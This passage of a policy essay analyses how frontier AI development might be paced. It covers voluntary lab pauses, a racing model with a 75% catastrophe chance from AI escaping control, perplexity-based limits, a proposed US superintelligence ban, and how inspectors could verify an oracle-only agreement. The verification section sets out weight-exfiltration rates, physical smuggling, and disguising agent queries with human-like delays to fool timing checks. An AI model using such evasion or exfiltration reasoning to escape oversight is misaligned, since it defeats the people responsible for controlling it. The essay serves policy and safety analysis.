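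The delay may have postponed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, forecast a median postponement of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it could use what it learned when training began.

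The same group expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in place throughout AI's transition to doing all AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

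OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

These pauses are evidence that companies will give up something for safety without being forced to. They are also consistent with the racing model, in which a leader can use its lead to take precautions, because six weeks is less than the few months that Amodei gives as the usual gap. If a company delayed for longer than its lead and let a rival pass it, that would be much better evidence that companies can maintain safety despite competition.

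Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to compare racing with a rule that binds every company. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slowly gives safety research time to accumulate, and one year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the later danger by almost two-thirds. In the model, three companies that race get from AI that automates programming research to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

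Gan took the 75% as an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario. The rule is also extremely strict. Under the model's formula, stretching 18 months to 69 requires cutting the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to about 0.06%. Halving that share would add only four months, because the companies' total computing power doubles every six months.

When one company adopts this rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

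The catastrophe in Gan's model comes from AI that escapes control. An honest oracle with no goals wouldn't cause that, so its owner could move faster without adding to this particular danger. The remedy in the model is for every company to release its discoveries at once, so that nobody can get ahead and they all slow down to the pace of the common rule. With an oracle, this would be unsafe because it would also give the discoveries to people who want to misuse them.

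### Limiting how well a model predicts

A shared rule needs something to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits that rival companies would share.

The test gives a model some text it hasn't seen and asks for the probability of each next word fragment. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

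$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (lower is better). That is a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. Companies would agree not to cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

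Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A limit that looked several years away in 2025 might now be months away.

The limit would apply to a pure predictor as well as to an agent, because perplexity measures how well a system predicts, regardless of its goals or tools. LawZero's Predictor estimates whether statements are true instead of guessing the next piece of text, so the test would need adapting. But LawZero argues that its system could in principle predict as well as a language model, and a Predictor that good would also reach the limit.

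The limit might even favour agents. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss. If companies can't improve prediction, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned could be more dangerous.

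Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities have risen about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies with no other way to improve might progress faster than that.

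A limit on perplexity alone would hold back a system like LawZero's, which avoids reinforcement learning from human feedback, while agents kept improving. This weakness is avoidable. Pachocki suggested basing the limits on other measurements as well as loss, and those could include tests of what a model can do after all its training.

Each company would also measure itself on its own code, so nobody could compare the results, and a company might choose code that makes its model look weaker. A shared test would fix this but would show everyone who was ahead. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer idea of its progress. According to the 2013 model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, so companies that share measurements without agreeing on a limit could be worse off than if they had shared nothing.

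### Would the American ban cover an oracle?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people can easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able "to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity.

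An oracle might fall outside the second definition, since it can plan but needs people to carry out its plans. It would clearly meet the first, which covers a system based on its ability, regardless of whether it can act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes that definition as covering systems that exceed human ability, without mentioning those that match it, but a superintelligent oracle would be illegal under either reading.

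The bill could also ban weaker oracles. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), it would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. An oracle could greatly accelerate that research just by telling researchers which experiments would work. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the leading companies' current models, because the bill's sponsors have said that today's AI can automate research.

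The bill therefore gives companies no reason to build oracles instead of agents. Tegmark and Aguirre would treat the two differently, because they want governments to encourage AI that people can control. An exemption for oracles would be easy to abuse, since adding some software is enough to turn an oracle into an agent. But banning both gives up the benefits of oracles, which may be safer.

Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors want the United States to seek similar bans abroad. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that improves itself. An oracle's owner could break such a law just by asking the oracle how to design its successor.

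### Checking an oracle-only agreement

If the leading companies, or the United States and China, agreed to build oracles but no superintelligent agents, each would want proof that the others were complying.

They would first need a definition that was hard to get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem with limits on the computing power companies use to improve AI. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their activities, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They preferred to sometimes count harmless work rather than miss work that matters.

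An equally cautious rule for oracles might let a model's output go only to a screen, for a person to read. Inspectors could apply this rule easily, but it would stop people from running programs the oracle wrote, which is one of its most useful applications. If the rule allowed such programs, one of them could be an agent, so inspectors would have to watch what people did with the answers as well as the oracle itself.

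The building is easier to check. An owner could keep the oracle in a sealed data centre with one outgoing cable, and inspectors could limit how much data the cable carried. If 10,000 people each read 100 pages of answers a day, at about 3,000 bytes a page, the cable would need to carry 3 gigabytes a day. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, so smuggling them out at that rate would take almost a year, even if the cable carried nothing else. But an employee could take them out on a portable drive in an evening, so inspectors would have to search people as well.

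This works much less well for an oracle that the public can use. If 100 million people each read ten pages a day, the cable has to carry 3,000 gigabytes a day, which is enough to transmit a copy of the weights every eight hours.

Inspectors could also check the timing of questions without reading them. A person who gets a page of advice usually takes minutes to reply, while software that acts on each answer may send the next query within a fraction of a second. Someone cheating could add delays to imitate a person, but would lose much of the speed that makes an agent useful. A slow agent could still do harm, especially if its plan took months anyway.

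The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could read the code that connects the oracle to other software. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators. Rival companies might accept one another's evaluators, or ones they chose together. Governments would find it harder to let foreign evaluators read everything their intelligence agencies asked an oracle, and without that access the evaluators couldn't rule out a second copy of the oracle elsewhere.

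Even with perfect inspection, other companies might have little time to respond if one broke the agreement, because it could connect a superintelligent oracle to the internet in an afternoon. They have more time when a company breaks a limit on training, since it needs months and a great deal of electricity to gain much from doing so.
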